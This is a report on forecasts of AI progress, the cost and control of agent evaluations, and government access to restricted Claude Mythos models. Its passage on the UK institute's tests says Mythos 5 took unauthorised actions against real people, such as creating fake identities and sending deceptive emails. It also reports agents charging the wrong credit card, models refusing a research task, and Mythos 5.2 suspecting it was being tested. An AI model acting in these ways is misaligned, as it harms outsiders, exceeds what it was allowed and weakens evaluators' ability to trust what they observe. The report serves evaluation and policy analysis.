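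In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. He had been too optimistic even though his company owns vast amounts of compute. A remark made afterwards is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded in advance, although an executive with products to sell has little reason to invent a disappointment.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that secret algorithms would give the United States a durable lead. The forum post *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks this as wrong because the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only about three to six months behind. His prediction that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 was still open.

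Anthropic's boldest forecast, that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027, is also still open. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside researcher gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it were more precise and included intermediate steps. He turns the forecast into testable claims and explains why he thinks it is unlikely to come true. In a later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he considerably raises his short-term expectations for AI on large programming jobs whose results are easy to check. This brings him closer to the companies' view, but only for this kind of work.

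### What outsiders did with inside information

Four outside researchers from METR got an unusual look at a company's internal progress when they spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They published their conclusions on 5 November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they estimated progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, to be very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models.

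The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had been revising its forecasts all year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had projected for five months later. They all now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

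This is the best evidence that inside information can change a forecast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the speed-up of AI research to be behind the scenario, and nine months later they judged it to be ahead. AI had improved in the meantime, so METR's access explains only part of the reversal. The new forecast may also turn out to be wrong, in which case the inside information will have made their forecast less accurate.

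METR considered 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace plausible. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the report as proprietary, so readers could not check the estimate. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

Other internal data have moved one outsider's view in the opposite direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI on real work. Between June and October, the length of task that models at OpenAI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's public chart would imply. Naam concluded that forecasters had relied too much on tidy tests with clear answers. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, so he and METR were looking at different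 companies as well as different kinds of work. Even a researcher with access to all of these data would have to decide which measure predicts future progress.

### Incentives and attention

Company leaders benefit from predicting fast progress because it attracts investors, customers and staff, and they lose little if they are wrong. Their public forecasts may therefore be more optimistic than their actual beliefs. Employees who expect slow progress have less reason to say so publicly. When insiders' forecasts prove too optimistic, it is hard to tell whether early access misled them or they were promoting their companies.

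Commercial interest doesn't explain every alarming forecast from an insider. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster killing very large numbers of people within six months. He also called for a pause, which would be unlikely to help OpenAI's sales. However, nobody can score his forecast, because "reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%.

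Outsiders can forecast badly for reasons unrelated to compute. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey ignored existing trends on Cybench. Others predicted RE-Bench scores above the test's theoretical maximum, though they could have worked out that maximum from information in the survey. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi makes the same complaint about the reaction to METR's report. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, and that people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier.

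He may be right about some of them. But outsiders who discounted the companies' claims were not necessarily inattentive, because the companies had an interest in making those claims. METR's visit added some independent confirmation. Many outsiders may have lacked a way to check a number that was already public.

Published track records are little help in deciding between these explanations. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by an investor, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether a 48% hit rate is good depends on how hard the questions were, and nobody can judge that without other people's answers to the same questions.

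### How to make the comparison fair

A study could settle much of this by asking company staff, academics and professional forecasters the same questions on the same day. It would have to separate staff who can use unreleased models from those who can't, and record how many years each person has worked in AI. The questions should cover competitors' models as well as the employer's own, and an independent body should judge how each question turned out. The study should leave out questions whose outcomes company staff decide, such as whether OpenAI will raise a risk rating.

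Suppose the average difference in Brier score between two groups is 0.03, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. Researchers would need about 200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, and more if many outcomes depended on the same few models. A single survey with five tests and a handful of risk questions, like the AI Digest's, is much too small.

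Researchers could measure the insiders' lead in months by repeating the questions every month. If outsiders' forecasts in March were as accurate as insiders' forecasts from January, the lead would be two months. They could compare that with Buck's guess of 2.5 months, although his guess was about usefulness rather than accuracy.

Researchers could test whether access or experience makes the difference by showing confidential test results to a randomly chosen half of the outsiders. If their forecasts improved, the information would be responsible. Companies would have to agree to share the results and let their staff take part. Staff answers would also need to be sealed and untraceable by their employer, or staff might give the forecast the company would like to hear.

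## What it costs to test an AI agent, and who controls the tests

Anyone who wants to check a forecast of AI progress needs test results, which cost money to produce. Testing a language model used to mean giving it a list of questions and marking its answers, which cost little compared with training it. Developers now also sell *agents*, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. One test of an agent can cost thousands of dollars. If only AI companies could afford such tests, everyone else would have to rely on the companies' reports.

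Paying for a test is also different from controlling it. A group may have plenty of computing power but no say in which dangers the test covers, or it may write the tasks but still depend on another institution to run them.

### Why agents are expensive to test

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service, and kept detailed accounts of their spending. The 21,730 attempts at individual tasks cost about $40,000 in total, an average of $1.84 each.

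The agents used over 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 per attempt, while a model can answer a multiple-choice question in a few hundred. Agents use more because they have to read the result of each action before choosing the next one, and developers charge for everything they read and write.

The cost of a test depends heavily on the model and on the *scaffold*, which is the prompts, tools and control software through which the model acts. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on websites, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and completed 42% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 with another scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40%. The team did not run the more expensive Claude Opus 4.1 on this benchmark because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, half as much as all their other runs combined.

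Some tests also require an agent to train models, so the tester has to rent chips. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes shared test data, lists prices for several such tests. One of them, MLE-bench, gives an agent 24 hours on one chip for each of 75 machine-learning competitions. One pass takes 1,800 chip-hours and costs about $5,500 with OpenAI's o1-preview, roughly half of it for the chips.

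PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, is more expensive still. An attempt at each paper cost about $400 in fees for OpenAI's o1, or $8,000 for all 20, and grading by another model added $1,320. The article puts a full evaluation at about $9,500. For groups that could not afford the full evaluation, OpenAI, which created PaperBench, also made a version that checks the agent's code without running it and costs about $4,200.

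### Why one run is not enough

An agent that completes a task once may fail it on the next attempt. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent that completes 60% of tasks in a single run can complete as few as 25% of tasks in all eight runs when the test is repeated.

Suppose a test has 50 tasks. An agent always completes 15 of them, never completes 10, and has a 60% chance on each of the other 25. It will average 60% per run, but luck alone will typically move a single run's score by about five percentage points. A tester comparing two models could easily mistake a difference of that size for progress. Averaging eight runs reduces the typical error from luck to under two points. Eight runs also show that the agent reliably completes only about 31% of the tasks, which matters more than the average to anyone who plans to depend on the agent.

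Repeating every test on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, and eight PaperBench evaluations of one agent would cost more than $75,000. Both figures are the cost of a single run multiplied by eight, not amounts anyone has spent. The leaderboard team has paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

Repeated runs do not correct a faulty test. On the original version of τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues also discovered, after paying for the runs, that one scaffold contained some of the test's examples, so they had to discard those results.

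### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Testers found that older benchmarks could be run with far less computation. In 2022 Stanford researchers spent the equivalent of roughly $100,000 to test 30 language models on 42 sets of questions. Others later showed that a hundredth or even a two-hundredth of the computation would have been enough to rank the models in nearly the same order. Many questions were redundant, because a model's answers to a few of them could be used to predict its answers to the rest. Other researchers cut a test from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%, by using a statistical model of each question's difficulty.

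The best comparable method for agents reduces the testing needed by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Agent benchmarks have few tasks. SWE-bench Verified Mini, for example, has 50, so it can't be cut a hundredfold. Each remaining task requires a long run whose result depends partly on chance. Tests in which the agent trains models allow almost no savings, because they measure the training itself.

The method for agents keeps only tasks with a past success rate of 30% to 70%. This preserves the ranking of agents, but it is less suitable for spotting a capability jump because it drops the tasks that hardly any agent has completed, where a new ability would probably show up first. Even with the full saving, eight runs of the whole leaderboard would cost about $90,000 to $160,000.

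### How the cost changes over time

Whether testing is getting cheaper or more expensive depends on the model being tested. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

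These trends are compatible because the best models use much more computation. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much, the price of the best score rises tenfold.

A university that waits a year can therefore study last year's abilities at a fifth or a tenth of the original price. But to get an early warning, it has to test the newest model while the price is highest.

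The evidence for falling prices is stronger than the evidence for rising ones. Gundlach and colleagues based the rising trend on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. The average price of running SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same, although testing some models cost thousands of dollars. The data also leave out newer agent benchmarks, which the researchers say are becoming prohibitively expensive.

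A tight budget can also make a model look weaker than it is. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant. But spending more doesn't always help. Higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of the 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark where Kapoor and colleagues compared it with lower effort.

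### When people cost more than computing power

Computing power is often the smaller part of the cost of testing an AI agent. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight AI research problems and gave each participant, either a human expert or a model, up to 40 hours on one H100 chip per problem. Participants decided which experiments to run, and the same AI coding agent carried them out for everyone.

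Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, while a run by the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282. Both figures include the coding agent and the chip, which cost at most $100 at $2.50 an hour. Most of the difference was the experts' pay of $119 an hour. Opus 5.5 also reached the same scores as the best human attempts with less than half the chip time (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37).

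Across the whole project, however, people and models may have cost similar amounts. The 24 human runs cost about $219,000. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 20 models six times on nearly every problem, or about 950 runs. If each had cost as much as an Opus 5.5 run, the total would have been about $270,000. But they had to pay the experts only once, while testing each additional model takes 48 more runs, which would cost about $13,500 at the same price.

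METR's RE-Bench has a similar imbalance. The chips for one pass by an agent cost between $140 and $840. METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours, which would cost up to $68,000 at TasteVal's rate of pay.

Engineers' time is another large expense. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a benchmark could take one person a week before they built shared software for it. At $119 an hour, a 40-hour week costs nearly $4,800, about ten times the average price of running the most expensive of their nine benchmarks. They left out cybersecurity, a dangerous skill, because the tests were too difficult to integrate, not because they lacked computing power.

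A tester can also run out of suitable tasks. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks.

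To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks of the kind the model usually fails. Someone has to write these longer tasks and find out how long they take a person, and extra chips are no substitute for that work. Paying a person for one attempt at a task that lasts 160 working hours would cost about $19,000 at TasteVal's rate.

Anthropic's tests fell short in a similar way for Model 2, even though the company had far more computing power than METR. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to avoid this ceiling by choosing problems whose best possible scores were far above what experts achieved. Each problem took them about 30 hours to design and build.

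These cases weaken the claim that computing power determines who can measure capabilities, but money still helps, because testing also requires paying experts and engineers.

### What different budgets can buy

The table groups tests by who could reasonably pay for them, assuming that a university group can find a few thousand dollars for one test, or somewhat more with a dedicated grant, and that an institute can spend several hundred thousand. Most of the prices come from the EvalEval Coalition's article. The TasteVal prices and the last row are rough calculations.

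| Test | What the price covers | Price | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Chips for one pass | $140 to $840 | University group |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 programming tasks | $4 to $1,600 | University group |
| GAIA (web search and reasoning) | One agent, all tasks | $8 to $2,829 | University group |
| MLE-bench | One pass | $5,500 | University group with a grant |
| PaperBench | One evaluation | $9,500 | University group with a grant |
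| TasteVal | One more model, six runs per problem | $13,500 | University group with a grant |
| PaperBench | One agent, eight evaluations | Over $75,000 | Institute |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models, nine benchmarks, eight runs | $320,000 | Institute |
| TasteVal | All human and model runs | About $500,000 | Institute |
| PaperBench | Eight evaluations of each of 100 versions of a model | $7.6 million | Company |

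A university can therefore afford most of these tests once, but it cannot afford to repeat them for every new model. In the article's example, comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each would cost more than $150,000. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent an average of $320,000 on compute every nine minutes, which is the price of the repeated leaderboard.

Developers have reason to do what the last row describes, because they want to know how abilities change during training. An outsider with $7.6 million still could not do it without the unfinished versions of the model, which closed developers do not share.

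Outsiders could save money by sharing results. The EvalEval Coalition points out that companies, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately to run the same models on the same tests, and publish only a final score. It has created a common format for detailed results so that others can reuse them. Kapoor and colleagues published all their agents' logs, which other researchers can search for dangerous behaviour without paying for the runs again. Kapoor's team had already found agents that used the wrong credit card to book flights.

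### Who controls a test

Testers who can pay may still depend on the companies whose models they test. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues credits to evaluate its models. The team also found that some providers replaced a model without notice but kept its name, so a researcher who repeated a test might unknowingly study a different model.

Developers can also block a test by how they train or restrict a model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused to work on one of the eight TasteVal problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn excluded Fable 5.0 because it refused so often. Test designers can also limit who runs a test. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their problems secret so that future models cannot learn the solutions. Another group therefore could not run TasteVal without their help, even if it had the $13,500.

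Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, offer a way to describe such arrangements. They examine four dimensions:

- *Power* has two parts. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and access to models.
- *Access* covers the terms on which evaluators can use those resources, including how long they last and whether anyone can withdraw them.
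- *Adequacy* is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough for its purpose and suits the place where people will use the AI system.
- *Independence* is whether evaluators can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

They applied these dimensions to twelve projects from 2022 to 2025 that concerned African languages, institutions or users. They worked from public documents and chose projects with enough documentation to analyse, so the twelve are not a representative sample.

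| Who decided the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| African team | African team | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |
| African team | Partly the African team | Lelapa AI | Partial |
| African team | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| African team | No models run | Critique of a medical benchmark, review of AI in universities | For the analysis only |
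| Shared | Outsiders | Kenya's part in a joint test of agents | Minimal |
| Outsiders | Outsiders | Kenya's part in a joint multilingual test | None |
| Outsiders | Outsiders | Studies of medical AI and fetal ultrasound | Not assessed |

The two most independent projects were not especially expensive. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied how much recorded speech a system needs to learn to transcribe two African languages. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for about 20 hours on advanced chips, which would cost roughly $50 at TasteVal's price. SAfriSenti, a South African project on the sentiment of social media posts, used university computers and paid cloud services, and volunteers labeled the posts. Resources limited both projects, but no AI company could end either one by withdrawing support.

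Uhura, a test of science questions and truthfulness in six African languages, was in a weaker position. African researchers designed it and published the results, but they relied on OpenAI's and Anthropic's online services to test the companies' models. OpenAI provided free credits, and several of the paper's authors worked there. Adan and colleagues are concerned that the companies could withdraw the access the researchers needed to continue. They do not report that OpenAI interfered.

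Such dependence is common. IrokoBench, another test of African languages, relied on five separate short-term sources of support. The access programmes these projects used do not renew automatically, and the commercial ones do not publicly state their rules on what researchers may publish.

The ultrasound study shows that a group can lack control for reasons other than a shortage of chips. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans to researchers in Barcelona, who adapted and tested a model that analyses such images. The whole study ran on one consumer graphics card. The paper credits ten people at African institutions as co-authors for collecting images but records no African role in the design or analysis.

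### Joint tests by safety institutes

Governments have also tried to share the work of testing. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that evaluate advanced models, published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of agents in July 2025. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of ten members did in each exercise, which produced 29 records because the United States did not take part in the third.

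The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led and ran models in all three exercises. Among the other members, Australia ran models in two exercises, and France, South Korea and the European Union's AI Office each ran them in one. The published reports do not record Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise.

In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform, wrote the guide for human reviewers and led the analysis. Kenyan staff reviewed the answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. Kenya had a larger role in the test of agents, writing ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore also ran those tasks and scored them with its own methods.

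Canada is far richer than Kenya, but its role was similar. Its staff translated and reviewed material in Cantonese and Farsi, wrote analyses for those languages and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. National income therefore does not explain which institutes ran models. The way the network divided the work may partly explain it, with the leading institutes supplying the platform and others contributing language skills. Running everything in one place may have been efficient, and Canada may have preferred this role. Adan and colleagues could not tell from the documents whether either country chose its role or had no alternative.

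The multilingual exercise used two open-weight models, which any institute with suitable chips could have downloaded and run, so developers' permission was probably not the obstacle.

The division of work may have had at least one drawback. In the test of agents, Singapore's automated scoring disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the scoring. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring system. The records do not show that giving them control would have reduced the errors.

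Only 22 of the 29 records describe what an institute did, because the report on the pilot names only its three leaders and the roles of the other seven members are unknown. Later reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, so Kenya or Canada could have run tests that no report mentions.

Adan and colleagues conclude that independence depends on control of infrastructure, but they caution that this is partly built into their definitions. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a group that depends on someone else's computers cannot score highly. They say the cases also show that control over design alone never produced more than partial independence. But this too follows largely from their scoring rules, which define partial independence as controlling the design and publication while relying on infrastructure that someone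 else can withdraw.

To test the link properly, researchers would need an outcome that is not part of the definition. They could check whether evaluators who rely on a company's credits publish fewer unfavourable results about its models, or stop testing sooner after a critical report, than evaluators who pay for their own testing.

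## Which governments could test Claude Mythos in 2026

Unlike an open-weight model, Claude Mythos ran only on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented, so a government that wanted to test it needed the company's permission. From June 2026, foreign governments' access also depended on what the United States would allow.

### A short list of partners

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to organisations that would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The programme, Project Glasswing, had 12 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and about 40 others that Anthropic did not name.

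The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that European authorities knew little about the model at that point. POLITICO asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had learned something from those talks about how the model worked but could not test it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would not say whether it was in contact with the company. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, was in contact with Anthropic under the EU's code of practice but did not answer questions about Mythos.

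The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had already tested the model, and it published its assessment the week after Anthropic's announcement. It found strong signs that Mythos Preview was a significant advance over earlier frontier models, at a time when models' hacking skills were already improving fast. It was not certain whether the model could break into well-defended systems. Other governments could learn from the assessment, but they could not use it to find out which of their own systems were vulnerable.

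Some governments prepared for Mythos without having access to it. In April, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the IT minister to discuss the risk Mythos posed to banks and told the banks to secure their systems, according to The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.

The White House opposed an early plan to widen access. The DeepLearning.AI article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Anthropic wanted to add 70 organisations that spring. The White House cited national security and questioned whether Anthropic had enough compute to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government.

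Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, after the EU had lobbied for it. The two sides then argued for months about the type and scope of that access, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

### The US order of 12 June

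Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, a version with tighter safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company in a letter that it could not provide either model to foreign persons, including its own foreign employees, or to any organisation outside the United States. This was the order that cut scientists off from Fable 5. *Under the Radar*, a July analysis from the America First Policy Institute that supports the Trump administration's AI policies, describes the terms from a reportedly leaked version of the letter. Anthropic responded to the order by shutting off both models for everyone, including its American partners.

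Lutnick reportedly acted because users could *jailbreak* the models, or get around the safeguards that limited their hacking abilities. Officials also worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. These are serious reasons to restrict a model that anyone can buy, because a hostile customer who jailbroke it would have much the same tool as a vetted defender. The order made no exception for allies, although these concerns are weaker reasons to keep Mythos from an allied government's testers.

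The order did not affect every version of Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that Dragos and Cisco kept Mythos Preview, which about 200 organisations had by then. Constantin also describes ENISA as cut off, but Bloomberg later reported that the agency was still negotiating its terms, so it probably lost an offer of access rather than a service it was already using.

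The US government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that they included more than 100 companies and institutions. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on Fable, but foreign institutions still did not know whether they would get Mythos.

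AISI was an exception, because it tested Mythos 5 in July. It gave the model internet access and turned off key safeguards. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during these tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. AISI attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they were not separate incidents. They show that a government tester can discover how a model behaves as well as how skilled it is, and that such tests can harm outsiders. AISI began building new controls to catch this behaviour earlier.

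### ENISA's access and the later versions

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that access came three months after the model's release to selected partners. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it followed five months of negotiations and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

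By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA would not receive. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that AISI did not have it either. Anthropic declined to comment.

The British institute regained early access in the autumn. It, METR and a company called Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results can mislead even testers with full access, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

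| Version | Selected customers | UK's AISI | EU's ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Results published in April | Offer in late May |
| Mythos 5 | June | Tests in July | Testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | By September | Reportedly no access | No access |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Tests before release | Unclear |

Other countries waited longer. The Indian Express reported in the autumn, after the EU's agency had begun its tests, that India's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) had only recently received Mythos. Anthropic now decides who may use Mythos through a verification programme, with tiers that set what each organisation may do with the model. In November it accepted Data Ingenious, an Indian company that runs an email platform, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity model*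 (2026).

By 1 December, vetted cybersecurity teams in the US public sector could use Mythos 5.2 on AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for sensitive American government work. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) notes that approved users can use it for work covered by US arms-export rules.

### How the United States arranged its own access

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test new models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was to oversee the tests through a task force called TRAINS, which also draws on defence, energy, health and intelligence agencies. The companies would supply models with few or no safeguards, so that testers could see what someone who got around the usual safeguards might do.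 The tests would focus on risks from hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The government did not publish the agreements' details.

On 2 June President Trump added a separate review through Executive Order 14409. Developers could voluntarily give the government a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA would develop classified tests to decide which models qualified. The order was meant to let officials learn what new models could do while there was still time to protect government networks and critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence.

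The US government also had a use for Mythos beyond safety testing. The Indian Express cites a Financial Times report of 4 June that Anthropic was helping the NSA deploy the model for offensive cyber operations and had engineers working inside the agency. A government that uses a model this way has a reason to want access before other countries, regardless of how safe it thinks the model is.

On 4 August the White House presented the details of the review to a handful of companies. Nolan reports that the review covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, although officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials asked for models as close to release as possible. A nearly finished model lets reviewers test what customers will get, but leaves them less time to act on a dangerous result than an earlier version would.

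The review appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. This spares open-weight developers some work, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

Meanwhile, CAISI became weaker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes CAISI as having no permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's managers had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence over its findings, while others think closer ties to the president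 could bring it more money and attention.

In September, six of the companies made another voluntary promise, signing a one-page accord with Trump that commits them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November would require developers to give the NSA access for 30 days before release, extendable by another 30, and generally to follow the agency's recommendations before deployment.

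### Secret terms

The White House decided not to publish the terms of its pre-release review. They were still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. The public therefore did not know which models qualified, what the tests measured or which "trusted partners" received early access.

The best argument for secrecy is that the review exists to give the government a head start. In August a columnist for Semafor argued that early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities helps with attack and defence, and that a government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway. He also thought the public should not expect a certificate of safety, because nobody yet knows how to issue a reliable one.

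Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that some details should stay classified because attackers could use them. He sees no such risk in publishing the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it. Without these, when officials approve or reject a model, outsiders cannot tell whether they judged it on its merits or on its developer's political connections.

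Londoño's distinction is persuasive because a public definition of "state of the art" would let a smaller developer know whether the review applied to it, without helping anyone attack a hospital. Under his argument, the government could still keep some of what it learns secret. Semafor's argument for secrecy is much stronger for the results of a cyber test than for the rules of the review.

Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to run the reviews so that the public could question them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects that private negotiations are turning into a licensing system in practice.

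### Models for internal use

Executive Order 14409 applies to models that a developer plans to release to others. The America First Policy Institute argues that this leaves out the best models, which companies use internally first. It estimates that in early 2026 these internal models were about two months ahead of the public frontier. The export order had a similar gap, because it named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not their successors. A foreign employee who lost access to Mythos 5 could still use a stronger model that the order did not name.

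The think tank worries mainly that the government doesn't know what these models can do. It also worries that a foreign government could steal an internal model that US officials had never seen, and might then have better hacking tools than the people defending American networks. The think tank proposes that the review cover any model that does at least as well as the company's best on the classified tests, at any stage of development. Otherwise, companies could avoid review of a model by saying they did not intend to release that version.

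The order may cover some internal models. It provides for talks between developers and officials to determine whether models "under development" qualify, though it is unclear whether officials would get to test them. Axios reported that the August framework limits employees' access to a model during the review. That limit would apply only to models that companies submit, so the review would not reveal a model like Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. State disclosure laws give officials some information about such models, mostly in summary form.

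### What European law allows

The European Union has stronger powers on paper. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to judge compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

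Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a developer refuses access, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ENISA has none of these powers, so its tests of Mythos were not an evaluation under the Act.

These powers apply only if the Act covers the model. In April Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act, told POLITICO that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. EU guidelines also cover internal use that is essential to a product or service in the EU, or that affects people's rights there. The Commission's position probably improved in June. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so the Commission could argue that selling Fable in Europe puts that model on the market, even if Mythos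 remains restricted. This argument is somewhat persuasive because the Act regulates the model separately from the products built on it, but Anthropic could reply that the two versions pose different risks.

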